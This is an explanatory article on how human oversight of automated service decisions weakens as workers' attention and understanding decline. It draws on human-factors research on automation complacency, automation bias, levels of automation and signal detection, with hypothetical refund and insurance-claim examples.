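# Human-out-of-the-loop service systems and whether workers' declining attention undermines oversight of automated decisions

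## What it means for people to be out of the loop in a service process

In a human-out-of-the-loop service system, software prepares or makes decisions about customers and no person effectively checks them. These are everyday decisions, such as whether to pay a refund or an insurance claim, how to answer a patient's message, or which job applicants to interview. Organisations that hand this work to artificial intelligence (AI) often keep an employee to catch its mistakes, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for the uses it classes as high-risk. The worry is that employees look less closely as the system proves reliable, and eventually stop checking its decisions even though that is still their job.

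The word "loop" comes from engineering, where the controller in a control loop senses the state of a machine, acts on it and senses the result. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, trace the phrase "out of the loop" to a 1972 patent in which Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace described a computer that could direct aircraft without the human controller. Experiments over the next decade found that pilots with a reduced role were slower to notice changes in how the controls responded. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the related phrase "human in the loop" to three fields: aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an action; and machine learning, where the human supplies feedback that trains the model. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026),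 in *Humanwashing*, complain that writers now use the phrase to suggest safety without making clear what the person in the loop does.

### One refund request

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) uses the following case in one of its experiments on how people check AI output at work. A customer asks an electronics retailer for a refund and mentions that the charger was missing. An AI system turns the request into a report for the finance department but leaves out the charger. A customer service representative, who has the customer's details, decides whether to forward the report. If the representative compares the report with what the customer wrote, they can correct the omission, and finance works from a full account. Otherwise, finance settles the claim using an incomplete report, and the customer may well be the first to notice.

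In this version the representative is in the loop, because no report leaves without approval. The retailer could also put the representative on the loop by letting the system forward reports by itself while the representative watches the queue and stops any that look wrong. If the representative goes to lunch, refunds pile up under the first arrangement but keep going out under the second. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the person in the loop as a gate and the person on the loop as a switch. The difference can be hard to see on a screen, where the same worker is a gate if a button releases a refund and a switch if it cancels one within ten minutes.

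It is harder to tell from a system's design whether someone is out of the loop. Merat and colleagues, writing about drivers, define all three positions by whether the person controls the vehicle and monitors the situation. A driver who does neither is out of the loop, and so is a driver who holds the wheel without monitoring the road. The service equivalent of that second driver is a representative who approves every report unread. Baum and Laux would say this representative is still in the loop, because no report goes out without approval, but is not an overseer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) likewise argues that an approval step people complete as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

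The disagreement is mostly about labels, and it goes away if "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how a process is set up, while "out of the loop" describes the worker's actual state. A worker whom the process chart places in the loop can then still be out of it. Merat and colleagues point out that drivers can be out of the loop to different degrees, and the same is true of service workers. A representative who checks the refund amount but skips the customer's message is partly out of the loop.

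Product literature uses the term in yet another way. Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich (2025), in *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*, sort customer service products from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow into six modes of shared work. They call compulsory approval "human in command" and keep "human in the loop" for systems that pass a case to a person when the software's confidence is low. ServiceNow's virtual agent, for example, typically does so when its confidence in what the customer wants falls below about 60%. Under this arrangement, a high-confidence report with the charger missing would never reach the representative. From here on, "in the loop" means compulsory approval.

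### Nobody assigned, or nobody looking

"Human out of the loop" has two meanings, and people slide between them easily.

Wulf and colleagues use "out of the loop" for full automation, where the company assigns no one to approve or supervise. Their example is Microsoft's field service software. Sensors pick up unusual vibration in a machine, and the system predicts a failure, creates a work order, books a technician and orders the parts. Wulf and colleagues recommend this mode only for repetitive, low-risk tasks in which an error does little damage and is easy to reverse, and only with a system that is right more than 95% of the time.

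Le and Kunz mean something else by the phrase. They write that as AI takes on more complex service tasks, workers may stop paying close attention to its output, resulting in "human-out-of-the-loop" service systems. In this case, the company has assigned someone to check the output, but that person no longer looks at it. Le and Kunz cite Mica Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) for the phrase. Endsley, who has studied the problem in aviation and other fields since the 1990s, blames poor information displays as well as inattention. In the refund case, a representative whose screen shows only the AI's report, without the customer's message, can therefore be out of the loop while working conscientiously.

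Full automation and a representative who has stopped reading may look identical to the customer, because in both cases nobody notices the charger. For the organisation they are very different. A retailer that has chosen full automation knows that it has no human check, so it can set a spending limit, audit a sample or make complaints easy. If the retailer instead has a representative who has stopped reading, it still counts that person as a safeguard and may let the system handle larger refunds as a result. Merat and colleagues make a similar distinction for cars, where poor performance by the system is not a failure of supervision if the manufacturer never meant the driver to supervise.

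The shift from one situation to the other can happen without anyone deciding on it. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep approving a system's prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. They argue that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

### Names for what goes wrong

Researchers have several overlapping terms for the ways a human check fails. They do not use these terms consistently, but the terms point to different causes.

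The worker needs *situation awareness*, which Endsley defined in 1995 as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. In the refund case, the representative sees that the customer mentioned a charger, understands that the report is incomplete, and expects finance to settle the wrong claim. Merat and colleagues stress that attention alone does not amount to situation awareness. A representative can stare at a report for five minutes without knowing what is missing from it.

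*Vigilance decrement* is the decline in people's detection of rare signals the longer they watch for them. For example, a supervisor monitoring live chatbot conversations might catch a false promise about delivery at one o'clock but miss a similar one at four. The cause is the time spent monitoring, and the supervisor's opinion of the chatbot need not have changed. A break may help. A review of the research, *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017), treats this decline separately from what happens to people who work with highly reliable systems.

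*Automation complacency* means checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. An insurance clerk who has seen no faulty claim since spring, and now opens one file in twenty, may be complacent even when fully rested. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), definitions generally agree on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performance fails as a result. Whether the clerk is complacent therefore depends on the norm. If the claims are nearly always right and a mistake does little harm, one file in twenty could be enough. Le and Kunz use the narrower term *AI complacency* for employees who knowingly or half-knowingly neglect to check what an AI has generated. Their experiments link it to low *monitoring accountability*, a worker's belief that they may have to justify how they checked.

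Workers who do check a system's output can still show *automation bias*, which means giving the system's recommendation more weight than the other available evidence justifies. A recruiter who reads a strong application but rejects it because the software scored it low makes a *commission error*, which means acting on a wrong recommendation. The formal definition of automation bias in *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), a study of hiring, also includes *omission errors*, in which people overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes the same bias in clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence. The effect is reportedly strongest when the system advises that a case is normal.

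In *over-reliance*, the worker follows the system because they think it is more competent than it is. A clinic employee might leave a drafted answer about dosage unchanged because they assume the system has consulted the patient's record, when it has no access to it. The 2017 review uses over-reliance and complacency more or less interchangeably. Le and Kunz insist on keeping them separate, and the refund case suggests why they are right. Publishing the AI's error record could correct a representative who overestimates the system, but it would do little to change the behavior of one who already knows that the reports contain mistakes and has forty other requests waiting.

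In a real office, the causes of missed errors occur together. According to the clinical safety paper, people are least likely to catch errors when the system is generally reliable, they are handling several tasks at once and their shift is ending. Someone who misses a mistake under all of those conditions could be complacent, tired or busy, and we can't tell which from the miss alone.

### The catch rate

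It helps to ask where the check broke down before asking why. To put an AI error right, a worker has to examine the case, spot the error and get it corrected. Let *a* be the chance that the worker examines the case, *d* the chance of spotting an error in a case they have examined, and *c* the chance that an error they have spotted gets corrected. The share of the system's errors that the human check finds and corrects is then

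catch rate = *a* × *d* × *c*

and for *N* cases and an error rate of *e*,

errors reaching customers = *N* × *e* × (1 − catch rate).

The three chances multiply, so a single low one makes the whole check weak. A worker who examines every decision and spots every error, but can get only a tenth of the errors corrected, has a catch rate of 10%.

Declining attention most directly lowers *a*. It can lower *d* too, when a tired worker opens the case and reads it badly, but *d* also depends on things that attention can't supply, as the missing charger shows. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-drafted legal documents, contrasts mistakes that are present in a text, such as an invented citation, with omissions. A reader can check an invented citation against the record, but nothing in the document points to what is absent, so the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. A representative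 who reads the AI's report with perfect concentration but never opens the customer's message has a *d* of about zero for the charger.

As for *c*, a worker may spot an error but lack the authority to change the decision or the time to argue about it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in the American food assistance programme SNAP, also separates correction from detection, although there the AI detects errors and people correct them. The AI flags 80% of the detectable errors, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among the flags, so 64% of the detectable errors are corrected. When review depends on the AI's flags alone, 17 jurisdictions reach the simulation's target if either rate is cut to 60%, and 21 do if either is raised to 100%, so it made no difference which step was weaker.

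The split also fits what specialists say oversight needs. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar, defines oversight as monitoring and intervening to reduce risk. They write that effective oversight depends on access to the relevant knowledge, power over the outcome, self-control and fitting intentions. Roughly, *d* depends on the knowledge and *c* on the power, while self-control and intentions mostly affect whether the worker examines the case at all.

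Strictly, *a* is the chance that the worker examines a case that contains an error. If workers open a fifth of all cases, *a* is higher than 0.2 when they are good at picking suspicious ones and lower when the errors are mostly in cases that look routine. The example below assumes that errors are equally common in the cases workers open and the cases they skip.

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a retailer handles 1,000 refund requests a month. At first the AI gets 5% of them wrong. The representatives don't trust it much, so they examine 90% of its reports, and they spot and correct 80% of the errors in those. Later the AI improves, and the representatives examine only 20% of the reports.

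| | AI error rate (*e*) | Chance of examination (*a*) | Catch rate | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors reaching customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5% | 0.9 | 72% | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| Later, large improvement | 1% | 0.2 | 16% | 10 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Later, smaller improvement | 2% | 0.2 | 16% | 20 | 3.2 | 16.8 |

Oversight is much weaker in both of the later months, when representatives catch 16% of the AI's errors instead of 72%. Fewer customers suffer a mistake than before if the AI's error rate has fallen to 1%, but more do if it has fallen only to 2%, and the break-even point is about 1.7%. A drop in checking therefore does not by itself show whether customers are worse off. Even at the 1% error rate, 8.4 errors escape, compared with 2.8 if the representatives had gone on examining 90% of the reports.

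A manager would have trouble seeing any of this. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) defines undetected errors in almost the same way, as volume times error probability times the share that review misses, and observes that institutions respond only to the errors that review detects. In the example, detected errors fall from 36 a month to about 3 when the AI's error rate falls to 2%. The manager would see an improvement of more than 90%, even though more wrong decisions reached customers. Naito also warns that failures increase if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. At a 1% error rate with lax checking, about 1,670 requests a month would bring the retailer back to 14 escaped errors.

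Counting errors also gives every error the same weight. Suppose the improved AI no longer misspells names or rounds a refund to the wrong penny, but still sometimes refuses a refund to someone who is owed one. The 8.4 errors that escape could easily do more harm in total than the 14 did, and they will if the average escaped error is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as before.

How much checking is enough also depends on how serious an error would be. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes a test in which an AI model, not a person, reviews financial statements. Looking up one line takes three minutes, a full check takes 27 minutes, and a missed error wastes ten hours, so a full check saves time on average only when more than 4.5% of statements contain an error. If a missed error wasted 100 hours, the threshold would drop to 0.45%. A system that is wrong 1% of the time falls between those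 thresholds, so a worker who skips the full check is being sensible if a missed error wastes ten hours, but complacent if it wastes 100.

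## Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment on taking over from an automated adviser

A worker can open every case and still fail to understand it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris's 1995 experiment suggests that automation makes this more likely, even when people keep looking at the information in front of them. It is the best-known experiment on the out-of-the-loop performance problem, which is people's reduced ability to notice a failure and take over after a system has been doing the work. Endsley and Kiris had flight crews in mind, but their participants were students and the task was navigating a car.

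An expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, helped the participants with their navigation decisions. Endsley and Kiris compared five arrangements:

- manual control, with no expert system
- decision support, where the system recommended a choice and the participant decided
- consensual control, where the system made the choice but needed the participant's agreement to act on it
- monitored control, where the system acted unless the participant vetoed its choice
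- full automation, where the participant could not intervene

Consensual control corresponds to the gate in the refund example, and monitored control to the switch.

Endsley and Kiris then made the expert system fail, so that participants had to navigate without it, and timed how long they took to decide. They also measured participants' situation awareness with questions, some about the data and some about what the data meant for the task.

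After the failure, participants who had been working manually decided fastest, those who had been under full automation decided slowest, and those under intermediate arrangements fell in between. Situation awareness followed the same order, but reported workload did not, so it is hard to attribute the result to overwork or boredom.

Participants who had worked with the expert system knew the data about as well as those who had worked without it, but their comprehension was worse: they were less able to say what the data meant. In the catch rate, this problem affects *d*, the chance that a worker spots an error in a case they have examined. Telling people to pay more attention would not obviously fix it. Consensual control, under which nothing happened without the participant's agreement, did not fully prevent the loss of comprehension.

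### Why watching might weaken understanding

Endsley and Kiris argue that automation lowers people's situation awareness, which slows them down when they have to take over because they must work out what is going on before they can decide what to do. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a 2000 talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley lists three things that can cause this loss of awareness.

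One is poor monitoring, which can come from vigilance decrement or from complacency.

Automation can also remove the feedback a person gets from doing a job by hand. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine. The pilot did not know about the failure until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

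The remaining cause is the shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route unaided has to compare the options and comes to understand the situation by doing so, whereas someone who receives a recommendation can read the same information without making the comparison. Similarly, people in memory experiments remember words they produced themselves better than words they only read.

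Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. If participants had stopped monitoring, they should have known less of the data, but they did not know less. The conclusion is still an inference, because going from manual control to full automation changes how actively people think, how responsible they feel and what they expect to have to do next, and the experiment varied all of these at once. Endsley also lists loss of skill as a cause of the out-of-the-loop problem, but it is unlikely to explain much here because the students had only just learned the task.

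Outside the laboratory, poor monitoring and poor understanding tend to occur together. Endsley's talk analyses the 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, in which the pilots entered the letter R into the flight computer to select a beacon called Rozo. In the computer's database, R stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the plane turned away from Cali. More than a minute passed before the crew noticed that they were off course. They then spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened while they continued to descend, and they showed no sign of knowing how close the terrain was. Better monitoring would have helped them notice the error sooner, but it would have helped less in the minutes that followed, when they were fully alert and did not understand what the computer was doing.

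Other evidence also points to comprehension. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites an experiment by Carmody and Gluckman in which higher levels of automation greatly reduced understanding in complex tasks. But Wickens's lecture slides, *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, say that at higher degrees of automation people both stop watching the process and fail to understand what the automation is doing when it fails. Endsley and Kiris's result shows that understanding can suffer without a lapse in attention, but it doesn't show that attention is unimportant.

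### Which parts of a task to automate

If passive work causes the problem, a designer could try leaving some of the active work to the person. Endsley and David Kaber tested this with a more detailed scheme that divided a task into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The scheme defined ten levels of automation by who does each part.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
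|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
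| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty students tried to eliminate coloured boxes that moved at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. They earned points for each box they eliminated and lost points for each one that got through. There were always too many boxes to deal with. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation failed three times, and the student had to work by hand for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen at random moments and asked the student about the situation.

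While the automation was working, students got through the most boxes when the computer helped only with implementation, as in action support and batch processing. Help with generating options was less useful. Endsley and Kaber (1999) report in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* that performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated options together than when either did it alone.

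Handing implementation to the computer also hurt recovery the most when the automation failed. Kaber and Endsley found that students recovered worst after batch processing and automated decision making, which let them line up boxes in advance for the computer to process. They attribute this to students thinking about the next boxes and losing track of the current ones.

The results for situation awareness fit poorly with the 1995 account. Again only comprehension differed between levels of automation, but this time students understood the situation better when the computer did or shared the selecting. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to the lighter workload, since choosing among fast-moving boxes takes time that a student could otherwise spend taking in the screen. Students working with automated decision making therefore understood the situation relatively well but still recovered badly.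 Understanding the situation was evidently not enough for a quick takeover, at least when people had been planning ahead.

So the two experiments gave conflicting results on whether handing over the choice harms understanding. The difference in time pressure may explain the conflict, but neither experiment tested that. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), keeping the final decision seems to have helped. Professional pilots flew a simulated mission in which the computer located and identified a target. They responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they also had to decide whether to release the weapon than when the computer handled everything.

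### The dispute over the lumberjack effect

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments of this kind. They tested the "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. This is the hypothesis that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails.

Because the experiments used very different tasks, the meta-analysis compares rankings. For each experiment, it ranks the conditions by how much they automate and by how well people did, then calculates Kendall's tau, which measures how well the two rankings agree. A tau of +1 means that more automation always went with better results, and −1 means that it always went with worse ones. For performance after the failure in Endsley and Kiris's experiment, tau is −0.84. This means that, of the ten possible pairs of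 the five conditions, the more automated condition did worse in seven and tied in three.

Across the experiments, the average tau was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after a failure, and −0.29 for situation awareness. These averages support the lumberjack effect, but results varied a lot between experiments. Only nine experiments measured performance after a failure, and five of those found that more automation made it worse. Endsley and Kaber's experiment had a tau of almost exactly zero because recovery was worst at levels 3 and 8 rather than at the most automated levels. The method also counts only whether a difference was statistically significant, so a tau of −0.84 could describe a delay of one second or thirty.

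The meta-analysis also found that the trade-off was much steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that spanned this change, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure is only tentative evidence, because just two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. If it holds up, it would be a strong reason to let service software summarise a claim but not recommend a decision.

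Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that any of this applies to skilled workers. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Only one of those four measured performance after a failure. It tested air traffic controllers, and the degree of automation made no difference to their performance.

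They also object to the idea of levels of automation. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had given their pilots a ranked list of automation levels and later dropped it, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that don't fit a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found the levels useful, and nobody did.

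In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the lumberjack effect on expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. A computerised system with three degrees of automation and a manual version helped crews test the plant's pressure relief equipment. During the test a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the fault no worse than the others and scored higher on the researchers' measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

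Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is the degree of automation) that the experiment had not tested what happens when the aid itself is wrong. The broken valve was part of the plant, and the computerised procedures, which worked throughout, should have helped operators deal with it. They added that the study had no measure of routine performance for comparison, and that with eight crews per condition it might have missed a real difference. They also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were, because an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. When the researchers asked operators directly about out-of-the-loop problems, the operators reported more of them with more automation.

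The point about the valve is good, but it depends on what counts as an automation failure, and Wickens has not always defined the term consistently. The lecture slides count both a stuck hydraulic valve and cases where automation merely does something the user did not expect. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that researchers have defined the term too narrowly in some places and too broadly in others, which makes it unclear what evidence would count against their models. The fifteen commentaries on their article have not settled the matter.

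Neither side has enough evidence to prove its case. Experiments on students doing unfamiliar tasks support the lumberjack effect, but there is hardly any evidence about professionals whose automated aid breaks down or gives bad advice. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open for real workplaces. An experienced claims handler might resemble the nuclear operators more than the students, since years of deciding claims give them an understanding that they keep even when the system gives good recommendations. A new employee who has only ever reviewed the system's recommendations does not have that understanding.

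### From navigation to a claims desk

Kaber and Endsley wrote about aircraft, factories and process plants, but one of the roles they describe resembles a claims clerk's. They call a person whose job is to accept or reject a computer's actions a "passive information processor", who is out of the loop in much the same way as someone watching a gauge. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke make the same argument about AI in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* They think systems meant to support a decision often automate it by accident, because they replace the person's own analysis and leave that person supervising.

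Of the experiments above, Endsley and Kiris's is the closest to work at a claims desk, because its participants received recommendations and had to make decisions. Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing a claim for water damage because the leak was gradual, but a plumber's note in the file records that a pipe burst on 3 March. A clerk deciding the claim unaided has to work out when the leak began, and can find the answer in the note. A clerk reviewing the recommendation may read the note attentively and remember the date if asked, but still miss the error because they never connect the note with the word "gradual".

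Wickens reports that in 12 of 15 studies, making automation more transparent reduced the harm from its failures, and in none did it increase the harm. Transparency here includes showing people the raw data behind a recommendation, which would help a clerk who sees only the recommendation. But Endsley and Kiris's participants already knew the data and hadn't done the thinking needed to make sense of it. An employer would address that more directly by asking the clerk to write down when the leak began, and only then showing the recommendation. This would use up some of the time that the software was supposed to save.

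The findings about speed carry over less well to claims work. Pilots have to work out what has happened while the aircraft keeps moving, but a clerk can reread the file, ask a colleague or leave it until the afternoon, and taking two minutes longer over a decision rarely hurts anyone. Claims are also largely separate from one another, so a clerk who loses track during one can start the next afresh. Endsley and Kaber's finding about lining up work in advance may apply to clerks who approve refunds fifty at a time while thinking about the next batch. However, it comes from a game in which players could lose points by looking ahead for a few seconds, whereas clerks can go back to earlier files.

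Some service work does resemble taking over a process while it is running. When a chatbot hands an angry customer to a support agent after ten minutes of conversation, the agent has to find out what the customer wants and what the chatbot has promised while the customer waits. A team leader may also face a developing problem that can't be seen in any single case, such as software that has misread every form since the insurer changed the form's layout on Monday.

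The experiments differ most from claims work in how people learn that something has gone wrong. In both of Endsley's experiments, the system stopped doing its job and the participants had to take over. A claims clerk gets no such signal, because a wrong recommendation appears on the same screen and in the same format as a right one. Decision time after a breakdown measures how well people cope with a failure they know about, whereas a clerk's main task is to notice unannounced failures. Poor understanding probably makes that harder too, since the clerk has to see that the recommendation does not fit the facts. But in the 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris did not measure how often people notice such failures.

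## Laboratory tests of how well people watch reliable systems for rare faults

Psychologists have tested how well people notice unannounced failures by asking them to watch an automated system while doing other work, or to search hundreds of images for something that is rarely there.

The best-known experiment of this kind is reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants were supposed to notice. For some participants, the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, was either low or high throughout. For others, it alternated between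 low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than participants whose routine kept changing. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency and presented the result as the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance.

The worry about service work is that people relax because a system is good. This comparison doesn't quite test that, since some participants in the constant group had a routine that was consistently poor. Perhaps people settle into a habit of checking once a system becomes predictable, but keep finding reasons to look again when it changes every ten minutes.

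When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. The failures were therefore not hard to see, and half an hour of watching did not wear people out, contrary to what vigilance decrement would predict. The combination of a steady system and other work hurt detection.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey used this point to explain complacency. They argue that it comes from how people divide their attention when manual tasks compete with an automated one. Manual tasks visibly suffer when people neglect them, but the automated task usually runs without help, so people attend more to the manual ones. On this account, workers can neglect a system without trusting it especially highly. Wickens similarly distinguishes trust, an attitude, from dependence, a behaviour. The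 two are usually positively correlated, but often weakly, and people with a high workload will depend on automation they don't trust.

Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. They say that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. If they are right, an employer can't expect much from reminding workers to check carefully. Wickens is more hopeful about one kind of training, in which people experience an automation failure before they use the system at work. The slides compare this to an inoculation, on the reasoning that people learn more durably from experiencing a failure than from being told about one. The two positions are compatible, because neither practice with a working system nor a warning that it might fail gives people that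 experience.

### When looking less is the right choice

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missed failures do not show complacency. A person with three tasks cannot look at all of them at once, so the sensible policy is to check each one according to how likely it is to go wrong and how serious a missed fault would be. A reliable system justifies fewer checks, so even an ideal operator will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. Suppose that a fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds and that the best use of the operator's attention is to check the gauge once every 20 seconds. An operator who does exactly that will still miss about half the faults. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher would have to calculate how often an ideal operator would check and then show that real operators check less often.

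The same reasoning applies in an office. Suppose an insurance clerk has an hour left in the day and can either check 20 of the AI's decisions or return customers' calls. If 1% of the decisions are wrong and each error costs £100, checking saves £20 on average, even if the clerk spots every error. If the calls are worth £50, the clerk should return the calls.

This makes complacency harder to prove, but how much checking is enough also depends on whose losses are counted. A wrongly refused claim may cost the insurer £100 in complaint handling and the claimant £5,000. A clerk whose manager counts calls may do the amount of checking that is best for the clerk, and perhaps for the insurer, but far less than the claimant's interests would justify.

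Parasuraman and colleagues can partly answer the objection by pointing to the group whose routine kept changing. Those participants had the same three tasks and caught more failures, so the constant group could evidently have caught more too. Whether they should have depends on how much the extra monitoring would have hurt their performance on the tracking and fuel tasks.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to settle the matter by calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation of this type. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* rates the efficiency of each way of dividing attention, so researchers can compare where people looked with where they should have looked. In the model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to earlier experimental data,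 they found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than the others, though they became more efficient over time.

Bagheri and Jamieson consider that improvement inconsistent with complacency, because people who were growing complacent should have moved away from the optimum during the session. Their result supports Parasuraman and colleagues in that people watching a steadily reliable system did divide their attention badly, but it counts against the usual explanation that people start out careful and then relax. An operator still learning to handle three tasks at once would also monitor inefficiently at first and then improve.

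The model's single optimum for all levels of reliability is also surprising, since it seems to follow from Moray and Inagaki's argument that people should check a reliable system less often. The optimum depends on the costs assigned in the model, so researchers who assign different costs could judge the same eye movements differently. The calculation is easier in one respect for a claims desk, because a clerk who looks away for ten seconds can still find an error in a file afterward. If nobody opens a file, that reflects a decision by the clerk or the employer about how to use the clerk's time.

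### Why people miss what is rare

A worker can also open every file and still miss errors because they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues showed this effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task, in which people reported whether images of luggage contained a weapon or other target. When the researchers cut the proportion of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the proportion of cases that contain a target.

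A person who reviews the output of a good AI system is, like the screener, looking for rare errors, although nothing in the screener's task is automated. Better AI makes errors rarer, and rarity alone may make people worse at catching those that remain.

The usual explanation comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide whether something is there when the evidence is uncertain. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task. Each decision has four possible outcomes, which *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out for airport screeners. In the refund example, the representative can flag a faulty report (a catch) or pass it (a miss), and can flag a sound report (a false alarm) or pass it (a correct pass).

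Signal detection theory separates two factors that both affect the miss rate. *Sensitivity* is how well someone can tell faulty cases from sound ones. The *criterion* is how much evidence they require before they flag a case. Two representatives with equal sensitivity will have very different miss rates if one flags anything slightly odd and the other flags only blatant errors.

The theory also gives the best threshold. Suppose that a report looks suspicious to some degree. Flagging it is the better bet if

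Flagging an item as an error has a higher expected value than passing it when P(error, given how it looks) × (value of a catch + cost of a miss) > P(no error, given how it looks) × (value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm).

The first bracket is what the representative gains by flagging rather than passing when the report is faulty, and the second is what they lose by flagging when it is sound. Bayes' rule splits the odds that this report is faulty into the odds for reports in general and the strength of the evidence in this one. The strength of the evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how many times more often a faulty report looks like this than a sound one does. Rearranging the inequality, the representative should flag the report when the likelihood ratio is higher than

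β = (P(no error) / P(error)) × (value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a catch + cost of a miss).

If the payoffs are equal, β is 1 when half of all reports are faulty, and the representative should flag any report that looks more like a faulty one than a sound one. When only 1% are faulty, β is 0.99/0.01 = 99, and the representative should flag a report only if it looks at least 99 times more typical of faulty reports than of sound ones.

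The consequences are large in a hypothetical month with 1,000 reports, 10 of them faulty. The representative is a skilled reviewer, whose suspicion is assumed to follow one bell curve for faulty reports and another for sound ones, with equal spread and averages three standard deviations apart. The representative always uses the best threshold, and the rows differ only in how much it matters to catch an error.

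| Stakes when a report is faulty, compared with when it is sound | Best β | Errors caught (of 10) | Sound reports flagged (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 99 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| 20 times as high | 5 | 8.3 | 21 |
| 99 times as high | 1 | 9.3 | 66 |

With equal stakes, a skilled reviewer who makes no mistake of judgement lets half the errors through, but would catch 93% of them if half of all reports were faulty. Missing half the errors is therefore not complacent in itself, though it is if the reviewer keeps a threshold of 99 when a mistake on a faulty report matters 20 times as much as a mistake on a sound one. Moray and Inagaki's point about how often reviewers look also applies to how much evidence they demand.

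The formula treats rarity and stakes as interchangeable, so making errors 99 times rarer but 99 times more important should leave the threshold unchanged. People don't seem to behave like this. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* rewarded participants for finding targets and found that an unequal distribution of rewards improved detection of the rare ones. But when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect. If that is true of reviewers at work, telling them that an error would be very serious will help, but less than the formula implies.

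### What changes when targets become rare

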